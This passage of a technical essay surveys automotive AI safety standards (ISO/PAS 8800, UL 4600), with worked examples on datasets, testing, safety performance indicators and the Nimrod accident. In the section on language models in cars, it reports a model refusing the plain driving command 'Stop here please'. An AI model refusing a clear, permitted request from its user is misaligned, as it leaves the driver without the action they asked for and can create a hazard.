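A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions, for instance that the person is within 50 metres and at least half visible. M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee it must meet, such as reporting a position within a metre of the true one. Because nobody can check every possible input, the requirement in practice is that, among inputs that satisfy A, the probability of meeting G is at least as high as an acceptance criterion. The guarantee can also limit successive errors or require that a network reporting 80% confidence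 be right about 80% of the time.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, derives such requirements for a hands-off driving function that works only on motorways. A learned component must recognise whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road running alongside for the motorway, the car might offer the function, and the driver might accept and let go of the wheel. The engineers assign this hazard no integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible. It still needs further work under ISO 21448, because somebody could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it.

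The engineers require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. A five-metre error in the satellite position must reduce accuracy by less than 1%. If the component's confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, in which it alerts the driver and slows down.

The engineers offer these figures only as a proof of concept, and the figures are not yet consistent. The component computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each computation counted as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the other limit allows one. They also suggest a vehicle-level target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the developer would still have to show that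 at most one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event.

Werling and colleagues object that the PAS assumes developers have already done the hardest step, which is to break the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates and assign them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue, as they did about ISO 21448, that the existing standards do not show how to do this at level 3. A developer can therefore follow the PAS carefully and still start from an error rate that nobody has justified.

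### Data and testing

A month before the PAS appeared, Ullrich and colleagues judged that automotive standards gave less attention than general AI standards to data and to the system's whole life cycle. Clause 11 of the PAS divides the life of a dataset into requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with a safety analysis to find gaps in the data that could cause harm. Developers must link each safety requirement to the dataset requirements that support it, and vice versa. If an engineer later deletes a batch of low-sun images, the team can use these links to find which safety requirement relied on the images.

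*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes requirements for a dataset's labels, such as a minimum number of distinct traffic signs or a note of how much of each object is hidden, and for the conditions of collection, such as country, weather, light and type of road. Combinations of conditions matter more than the separate conditions, because a dataset can include every condition many times and still contain no picture of a wet rural road at night in one of the countries. Four countries, five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four types of road make 240 combinations. The paper describes collection as an optimisation problem, in which the developer covers as many combinations as possible in as few kilometres as possible.

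Datasets also change after the first release. Developers collect wrong predictions from cars on the road, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again, in a cycle the industry calls a data flywheel. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. The flywheel is good at correcting mistakes that a driver or program flags, but it misses those that go unnoticed.

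Under Clause 12, developers test the model, its pre- and post-processing and the assembled system to verify that the AI system meets its own safety requirements. They then validate it as part of the larger vehicle system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists suitable methods. Testers can measure error rates with a confidence interval, add noise to the inputs, or use the model's gradients (which show how its output responds to small changes in its input) to search for inputs that cause errors. Simulation can supply rare situations, but developers must validate the simulator against real data.

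### Combining numbers with arguments

Burton points out that developers can never know the true distribution of road situations exactly, and the mix of test images can decide whether a detector passes. Suppose a detector must find 99.8% of vehicles to pass, and it misses one in 1,000 in ordinary light and one in 50 in low sun. If 1% of the test images show low sun, the measured miss rate is about 0.12% and the detector passes. If low sun makes up 10% of winter driving, the miss rate on the road is about 0.29%, above the 0.2% limit.

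Clause 8 of the PAS gives both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments a role in the assurance argument. In this example, the target is 99.8% and the test result is evidence that the network meets it. The claim that 1% is the right share of low-sun images needs its own support, perhaps from weather records and a log of when customers drive. Burton would add evidence on how the network's weaknesses behave, how well development measures suppress their causes, and how many of the remaining errors the car's checks catch. Some of this evidence is numerical, but no formula combines it into one probability, so the assessor has to decide whether the pieces support one another.

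Burton expects that for many applications developers will be unable to make a convincing safety argument unless they restrict the conditions of use or accept that the function will often be unavailable. The PAS allows for this. Skoglund and colleagues explain that engineers must revise the safety concept of the surrounding system when the AI system cannot meet its requirements or the developer cannot produce enough evidence that it does.

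### After release

Clause 14 calls for "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" while the vehicles are in use. If electric scooters became common in a city after a car went on sale, the claim that the training data resembled the city's streets would weaken, even if the car had not yet hit anyone. The manufacturer collects field data, evaluates the risk and chooses a countermeasure, which may be retraining. It must then revalidate and reapprove the modified system before putting it back on the road.

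Re-approval can take longer than the time between software updates. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect that time to shrink from years to months or even weeks. In the earlier example of unnecessary braking, a hundred cars needed two months to complete the 150,000 hours of validation. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month would never finish validating one version before the next replaced it. It would have to test mostly in simulation, or argue, with supporting evidence, that some of the old test results still applied to the new model.

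### Where ISO 26262 stops working

ISO 26262 still suits the parts of an AI system that people program by hand. Skoglund and colleagues keep a conventional pre-processing component under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. Burton adds that established checks for programming errors, such as division by zero, may still work for the software that trains and runs a model. These checks do not detect whether the model has learned the wrong thing.

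Researchers had studied this problem for years before ISO took it up. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the effects of machine learning on the standard's safety life cycle and recommended changes. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then assessed and adapted its requirements for the software process. The PAS has its own gap analysis in Annex C, which runs to about seven pages and is not binding. The main mismatches are these:

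| Classical expectation | Why it fails for a trained model | Where the PAS deals with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers check the component against a complete specification | Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixel values | Clause 9 (safety requirements) and clause 11 (data) |
| Engineers divide software into small units and test each one | The weights act together, and few have a task of their own | Annex F (software units in neural networks) |
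| Reviewers read the code to find faults | The code can be correct while the fault lies in millions of weights | Clause 13 (safety analysis) |
| Tests run every statement in the code | A single photograph runs nearly all of it, whatever the network gets wrong | Clause 12 (verification and validation) |
| Engineers resolve every error they find | Some errors always remain | Clause 8 (assurance argument) |

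Code coverage is the most misleading of these, because a tester could report 100% statement coverage after showing the network one picture of an empty road.

### A battery gauge with 372 faults

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and the PAS to a neural network that estimates an electric car's state of charge, the percentage of battery capacity remaining. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They did not need ISO 21448, because the component has no complex sensors such as cameras.

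They placed the network in a safety cage, a simple conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature. The monitor can block the network's estimate before it leads to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 with familiar tests and apply the PAS to the network. The network would have no safety requirements only if the monitor caught every dangerous failure. It does not, and the team left several tasks with the network, including coping with signals that stick at one value or drift by a constant amount.

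To test that ability, the team took an existing network that bases each estimate on 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The software scales every reading to a value between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. The team forced one bit at a time to 0 or 1, from the third bit to the last, for each of the three inputs. For each of the resulting 372 faults, they compared the estimates with those from clean data.

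Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings most, but those distortions affected the estimates least, because the network weights its inputs in a way its users cannot see. The effect of a fault also depended on the state of the battery. With the eleventh bit of the voltage stuck at 1, significant errors appeared only below about 44% charge.

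The number format explains that threshold. Forcing the eleventh bit to 1 leaves a reading of 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. The scaled voltage drops below 0.5 as the battery empties, so a tester who tried this fault only on a full battery would have found nothing wrong. A range check would catch 1.6, since no valid reading exceeds 1, but it would miss the same fault at 0.2, which becomes 0.8.

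The study provides only part of the evidence needed for an assurance argument. The team did not test the monitor and set no limit on the acceptable error. The training data came from only six discharge cycles. The network was most sensitive to voltage, which the monitor also reads, so a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both. An assessor would want to know whether the network and monitor use separate voltage sensors.

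### Language models in the car

Carmakers have begun to explore using large language models to turn spoken commands into driving actions. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined whether existing standards could support a safety argument for such a system. Three of the four researchers work at the University of York and the fourth at Jaguar Land Rover. They drafted an argument about one hazard, delayed steering, and found that the solutions available under both ISO 21448 and the PAS were incomplete.

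A carmaker that builds a pedestrian detector can choose the images and follow the dataset life cycle from the start. If it buys a general-purpose language model, it doesn't control the training or the data, so it cannot trace a safety requirement back to the data as clause 11 expects.

The PAS covers value alignment only in a few short sections. It defines value alignment as AI behaviour in line with human values and the expected human intent of the system, and suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks, reward modelling and value specification. Feakins and colleagues find that reward modelling (training a model on human judgements of its outputs) takes resources that usually only the model's developer has. For a carmaker, value specification mostly means written instructions to the model. These remain untested in safety-critical use unless the carmaker tests them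 in its own vehicle.

The researchers then ran Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's speech and has a language model choose a driving script. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models, outside a real vehicle:

| Model | Mean time from speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with a simple keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
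| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17 s | 105 s | 63% |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost three kilometres in 105 seconds. The last column is weak evidence because the keyword rule does not measure correctness. For example, it maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the clearest error when it replied to "Stop here please" that it could not assist with the request.

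Feakins and colleagues treat that refusal as a failure of value alignment. An engineer could equally call it a functional insufficiency, since the car received a clear command and did not act on it. The label affects which clauses a developer consults, but the hazard is the same. Thirty commands show that such failures occur but not how often, as the researchers acknowledge. Faster models may solve the timing problem, but access to the training data depends on what the model's developer is willing to share.

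### The replacement projects

ISO had already listed the project by August 2022, when *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described its scope. According to ISO (2024), the project completed the committee draft stage on 27 March 2024, and the specification was published on 13 December. A PAS is meant for urgent needs, but this one took well over two years.

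ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, less than 14 months after publication. ISO's *New work items* (2026) shows that it registered proposals for two successor parts the same day, both again as PAS. The committee abandoned the proposal in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) on 16 March and also dropped the other part. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for full International Standards on the same two subjects.

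ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts for the whole series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and a life cycle that do not depend on the type of AI or its application. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, so the committee can revise the text on a fast-moving method without reopening the rest. Because the first two parts are general, they may offer a developer of pedestrian detectors little more detail than the PAS does. Practical examples are to come in a separate Technical Report. Work on it began on 2 June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), the project's entry at DIN, the German standards body.

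The PAS can last at most six years, until December 2030. If the 36 months that ISO allows for approval run from registration, the new parts must be ready by October 2029, or by October 2030 with the one-year extension, about two months before the PAS would end. The committee could gain time by converting the PAS into a Technical Specification, but only with a two-thirds majority.

The outcome also affects another provisional document, ISO/TS 5083, a Technical Specification published in 2025 that covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies the PAS to such systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the annex as dealing with the safety and cybersecurity of AI. ISO's committees wrote the two texts at the same time, and the PAS takes up concepts from a draft of the annex. Because committees can keep renewing a Technical Specification,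 ISO/TS 5083 could outlast the PAS. Its committee would then have to rewrite Annex B to fit the new ISO 8800 series, or leave developers of automated vehicles with an annex that applies a withdrawn document.

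## Standardizing the argument instead of the product: UL 4600

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both rely on an argument that the developer writes and an assessor judges, but neither lists everything that the argument for a driverless vehicle should cover. UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is largely a list of topics that such an argument should address. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and sets requirements for the content of their safety cases, not for the vehicles' design.

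UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is best known for the safety marks on electrical goods. A non-profit body, now called UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), writes the standards, and a separate company, UL Solutions, sells testing and assessment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, who ran the safety firm Edge Case Research, spoke there, and UL then approached him about a standard. Philip Koopman, the firm's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. After hundreds of comments, a panel of 31 voting members approved the text. The members came from technology companies, insurers, universities, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation,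 among others. UL published the 281-page standard on 1 April 2020.

### No pass mark and no prescribed technology

"We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology. "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard sets no pass/fail criteria, acceptable levels of risk, benchmarks for road tests or ethical requirements for the decision to release a product, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. A company may use any sensors and design process. It need not follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, though most developers will probably use ISO 26262 or a similar standard and cite the results in their safety case.

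The panel could hardly have set a pass mark. In 2020 no company had put a self-driving vehicle on the mass market, and the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. A mileage requirement would have been impractical because deaths are so rare, as Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed. According to a news story from UL's testing business (UL, 2023), the developer must instead argue that a combination of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests shows an appropriate level of safety, both for the first vehicle and for each software update. The standard does require a few working documents, such as a log of hazards, but UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that any reasonable method of finding the hazards can be acceptable.

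The panel gave the safety case a broad scope. It must cover the "item", which means the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, such as maintenance, data networks and support services. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a group of robotaxis that stopped in the street, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Under UL 4600, the phone network is part of the item if the car cannot operate safely without it, although an engineer who analysed only the car might consider it someone else's responsibility. The standard also counts damage to property and the environment, and harm to animals, as losses.

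UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, and that carmakers usually judge one hazard at a time. Suppose engineers find 200 hazards and reduce each to one expected death in 10 billion miles. Each looks negligible alone, but together they would cause a death every 50 million miles, nearly twice the American rate of 2013.

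UL 4600 does not cover human drivers. If a car has to return control to its driver, as BMW's traffic-jam system does, the developer must show that the car performs the handover correctly. Whether the driver is awake and ready to take over is a matter for other standards.

### Clauses and prompt elements

Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the standard, consist of numbered clauses. Each clause states a requirement for the safety case, followed by "prompt elements", which are more detailed points to consider. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the grades of prompt element as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A fifth label, "pitfall", marks mistakes that developers are prone to make. The prompts range from the routine to the unusual, including a lightning strike on a moving vehicle and black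 tyre treads on fresh black asphalt.

Koopman described the prompts in UL 4600 as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They address a weakness in ISO 21448, which is that engineers will not test for a hazard, such as low sun, if they have never thought of it. With the list, a start-up with 20 engineers can draw on the experience of everyone who contributed to it.

Developers can leave out topics in UL 4600 that do not matter for their vehicle, but they must justify the omission, and an assessor can dispute their reasons. For example, a robotaxi company in Phoenix might omit snow-covered lane markings because snow lies outside its operational design domain. The assessor could then ask what the car will do if it snows anyway. There is no driver to decide to stay at home, so the car must recognise for itself that it should not set out, and it must reach a safe place if snow starts during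 a trip.

The lists are explicitly incomplete. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the scope text of the third edition, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add their own items. This is sensible, since the panel could list only the hazards its members had thought of. The first edition's prompts, for example, were written with light road vehicles in mind, so the maker of a driverless mining truck would have had to add much of what matters in a quarry. But the qualification is easy to forget. A team that has worked through all 281 pages may well think its safety case is complete, and an assessor using the same document may make the same mistake.

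### From a prompt to an assessor's question

Pedestrian detection shows how the parts fit together. Chapter 8 covers sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the draft that the panel voted on in 2019. Under clause 8.4.1 of that draft, the developer claims that the vehicle's perception performs acceptably and must support the claim with at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses an object that is there) and the false positive rate (how often it reports one that is not). Both are needed because software that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one but would keep the car from moving.

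The draft set no limit for either rate. The developer has to work out acceptable rates from the way the vehicle drives. ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) supports the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians with two others, that it steers around the pedestrians it has detected and that it stops if it cannot steer around them. Both cover only pedestrians the vehicle has detected, so the developer also has to claim that it detects people in time, and the error rates are evidence for that claim.

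Suppose a robotaxi company records 20,000 encounters with pedestrians, and its software detects the person too late in 20 of them, a miss rate of 0.1%. The standard covers vulnerable road users, so an assessor can ask for separate results for wheelchair users. If the company has none, the assessor has found a gap without needing to understand neural networks. If it has them, they may show that wheelchair users account for 100 of the encounters and 10 of the misses, a miss rate of 10%, compared with 0.05% for everybody else. The company can then retrain the software, add a sensor or keep the cars away from places such as hospitals until it has fixed the problem.

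Suppose the company's repair reduces the miss rate for wheelchair users to 0.5%, ten times the rate for other pedestrians. UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate that the assessor could use to reject this result. The company has to argue that the rate is acceptable, perhaps because the car slows down whenever it detects an object it cannot classify, and it needs evidence for that claim too.

### Testing the argument against field data

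Even a sound safety case can become wrong when streets, software or people's habits change. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If a quantity crosses its threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within bounds.

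Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard on behalf of Edge Case Research, said the indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes. Leading indicators count events that may precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. A note in chapter 16 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

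A calculation shows the reason for that rule. Suppose the company chose how fast its cars pass parked vehicles by assuming that somebody steps out less than 15 metres ahead no more than once in 10,000 miles on average. It would then expect at most ten such events in 100,000 miles. If its cars record 25, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of one in 10,000 miles would produce 25 or more only about once in 20,000 stretches of that length. Cars that killed people at the American rate of 2013 would cause about 0.001 deaths over the same distance, so a company that counted only deaths would learn almost nothing from those miles.

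The developer also has to set the threshold. If the company investigated whenever it counted more than ten events, it would raise a false alarm in about 40% of periods even if the true rate were exactly one in 10,000. If it waited for more than 20, false alarms would be rare (about one period in 600), but it would miss a doubling of the true rate more than half the time. Collecting data over more miles reduces both kinds of error but delays the warning. The standard leaves the choice of threshold to the company, whose managers may prefer one that rarely triggers an investigation.

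Several prompts connect the indicators to the rest of the engineering work. Developers must record which version of the vehicle produced the data and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. The standard also strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later results. If near misses halve but crashes do not, counting near misses is a poor way to predict crashes.

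Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, examined how this approach could fail. A safety case may be too large to attach an indicator to every important claim. The warning may come too late, or engineers may be unable to find its cause. The researchers propose further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to monitor the first ones. One raises an alarm when a crash occurs although no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. Another raises an alarm when the same threshold is crossed again before the engineers have finished analysing the previous violation, a sign that they cannot keep up. The proposal is still untested, and the researchers call it an initial step.

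The count leaves out mistakes that go unnoticed, as a data flywheel does, so it may look best where perception is worst. To find those mistakes, the company would need an independent source, such as a second sensor or staff who review samples of video.

### Who may assess, and what they check

UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. Koopman's unofficial guide, Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, describes how the two divided the work in 2021. Members of the development team use their expertise to examine the technical content in the self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its claims can be traced to their evidence.

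One drawback of this division is that an audit for completeness can miss flawed tests. It would reveal that the robotaxi company had no results for wheelchair users, but it would be less likely to reveal that all the tests used the same model of wheelchair, or that the simulated headlights were unrealistically bright. The people best able to notice such flaws are the ones who built the system and want to release it.

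The independent assessor may be an employee of the company. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, and UL (2023) calls a trusted third party "a crucial element", though UL Solutions sells such assessments. The company does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside. The assessor reports how far the company has met the requirements but does not reproduce the safety case, and the company may keep this report private too. The process does not produce a certificate. Koopman said that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

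Confidentiality probably made the standard easier for companies to accept, since competitors could learn a lot from a full safety case. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from learning whether conformity to UL 4600 reduces crashes, because they don't know which vehicles conform.

### Three editions in three years

ULSE keeps the standard under continuous maintenance, so the panel, now called a technical committee, can revise it when necessary without waiting for a periodic review. ULSE's *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) describe an online system where participants can submit proposals, comment and vote at any time of day. Anyone with an interest can register as a stakeholder and take part in revisions, but stakeholders can't vote. The committee decides by consensus, and people who object to its actions or ULSE's can appeal.

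A robotaxi operator that discovers a new hazard can therefore propose a prompt the next day, without going through a national body as it would at ISO. Because frequent changes may force companies to rework their safety cases with every new edition, the standard lets them use an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformity.

The committee has produced three editions:

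| Edition | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 April 2020 | New standard, with prompts for light road vehicles that carry passengers or cargo |
| Second | 15 March 2022 | Revised requirements for safety cases, hazard logs, assessment, sensors and object tracking; occupants must be able to get out safely on demand |
| Third | 17 March 2023 | Trucks and platoons; a more precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator; requirements for behaviour after an incident |

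The second edition corrected some of the first edition's vocabulary. It replaced "self-audit" with "self-assessment" and, according to ULSE's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, revised the treatment of external as opposed to independent assessment. The third edition drew on road experience, adding material on crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions, hazards from vehicle functions that switch on after a crash, and instructions for emergency crews. Seven months later, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, then dragged her along the road as it pulled over.

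Fratrik and Nneji announced that work on a separate standard for driverless trucks, UL 4600-2, would start in the autumn of 2020. Its panel then concluded that driverless trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify a second standard. ULSE merged the two panels, and the third edition of UL 4600 added truck examples to the main text. A heavy truck takes longer to stop than a car, but under UL 4600 this affects the numbers in the developer's argument and not the topics it must cover. A standard with a fixed detection distance would have needed a different figure for trucks.

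Koopman expected a new edition every year or two, and UL told Mobility Engineering Technology to expect one about annually. The committee kept to that pace until 2023 and then stopped. In June 2026 the web store of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits ULSE, still listed the third edition as the most recent, and the catalogue entry for ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) showed no later revision. The text has thus gone unchanged for more than three years, although the procedure allows constant updating. In that time, robotaxi and driverless truck services expanded and ISO published its specification on machine learning. The committee may have judged that its list of topics was still adequate. Because UL 4600 lists topics and not methods, it should go out of date more slowly than a technical standard.

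### Companies that say they use it

Fratrik and Nneji listed 13 companies as supporters in 2020, among them Aurora, Argo AI, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit, along with three insurers. Supporting the standard did not mean conforming to it, and any company that sat on the panel had reason to praise it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi operator's account of its own methods, describes UL 4600 neutrally as a "suggested standard". ULSE reported in 2023 that China was adopting the text as a national standard and that a Japanese research institute was studying it.

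The most substantial public evidence concerns Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States. In June 2026 Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research) announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It compared the safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262, other standards and guidance from the US vehicle safety regulator, and found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself.

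The announcement does not state that Aurora conforms to UL 4600, and it gives no sample size. If a safety case has 1,000 claims and ten are unsupported, a random sample of 50 claims would include none of the ten about 60% of the time. An experienced reviewer would choose claims to check better than chance would, but outsiders cannot tell how much better.

The people involved also know one another well. Edge Case helped to write UL 4600. Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, was among the first members of the UL panel while he worked for Uber, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that the chief executive had no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing the report. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people are competent to judge a safety case, but they make the review weaker evidence than one by an unconnected firm. The companies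 describe the review, which came six years after the first edition of UL 4600, as one of the first comprehensive outside reviews of an entire safety case.

### Can an unsafe vehicle conform?

Critics noticed the missing numbers at once. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey of testing methods, lists the standard's lack of benchmarks for road tests and of criteria for safety or performance as a limitation. Koopman and Widen explain that under UL 4600, an item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and that whoever writes the safety case is responsible for deciding what "safe" means. A company could declare three deaths per 100 million miles acceptable, nearly three times the American rate of 2013, and then prove convincingly that its cars stay below that level. An assessor might object that such a case is not "compelling", as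 the standard's definition of a safety case requires, but could not point to a limit the company had exceeded.

Koopman does not claim that conformity guarantees safety. He told Mobility Engineering Technology that "acceptably safe" means the rate of losses is acceptably low, and "it's not going to be zero". In his view, companies can build the vehicle however they choose but must follow rules when showing that it is safe, which makes their explanation believable. A statement quoted in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* says that conformity promotes more rigorous engineering, but that a safety case is only one part of a complete assurance framework, which also needs other standards and tests.

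Koopman and Widen also object to the obvious threshold, that a driverless car should be safer than a human driver, because the available figures for human and automated driving rarely cover the same roads and conditions. An average can also hide a shift of risk onto one group, a problem that ISO 21448 addresses with a separate test for specific road users. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents the San Francisco Fire Department reported, 11 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

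This is a good argument against using a single number as the only test, but a weaker one against using any number, since a regulator could set a maximum death rate and also require a safety case for everything the average conceals. It also doesn't answer the complaint that a company chooses its own level of acceptable risk. Koopman (2024) partly concedes this point by proposing a new definition, under which risk is acceptable only if the safety case shows that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. Koopman and Widen want safety to include legal and ethical limits as well as the avoidance of crashes, so a car that broke traffic law could not make up for it with a low overall crash rate. The company would lose some of its freedom to define safety for itself, but only if someone else chooses the constraints.

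## When the safety case was wrong: the Nimrod aircraft and the Cruise robotaxi

In September 2002, new British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) faulted the safety case, which had been the last good chance to prevent the loss.

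### A hazard on the list that nobody assessed

A pipe at about 400 degrees ran close to fuel in the bottom of the Nimrod's fuselage. According to the Review's executive summary (reprinted by a training firm as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), the danger built up in three steps. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct between the engines in about 1969, added a branch to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct most likely caused the fire. The crew could not reach the bay where the fire was, and it had no automatic fire suppression. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling and that the aircraft exploded about six minutes later.

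BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

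BAE's engineers listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. When they handed over their work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately hidden the scale of the unfinished work from its customer.

The ministry's team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later accepted that it should have graded an explosion in the bay as more likely than "improbable", which would have required further action. Nobody disputed that a fire there would be catastrophic, so the decision depended on how likely it was.

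Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case relied on that assumption when it should have tested it.

If a hypothetical fleet of 15 aircraft each flew 500 hours a year, it would complete 225,000 hours in 30 years. By the formula used earlier for test-driving, completing those hours without a fire would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one fire in 75,000 hours. At that rate the fleet would still lose an aircraft every ten years on average. The record is even weaker evidence if the aircraft has changed. For a Nimrod with permanent refuelling equipment, only the 12 years between 1989 and 2001 would count, and those 90,000 hours could not rule out a fire every four years. The ministry was also flying its ageing aircraft harder from the late 1990s. In November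 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the branch of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have been a "wake up call".

The checks also failed. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The air and ground crews at the Nimrod's home base were the people most likely to know where fuel leaked, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

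Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for maintainers and operators, and to call them "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had advised him that people writing such a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and a new Military Aviation Authority took over regulating airworthiness.

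### The Cruise collision

The Nimrod engineers had listed the fatal hazard and then dismissed it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, seems not to have anticipated the hazard that led to its collapse.

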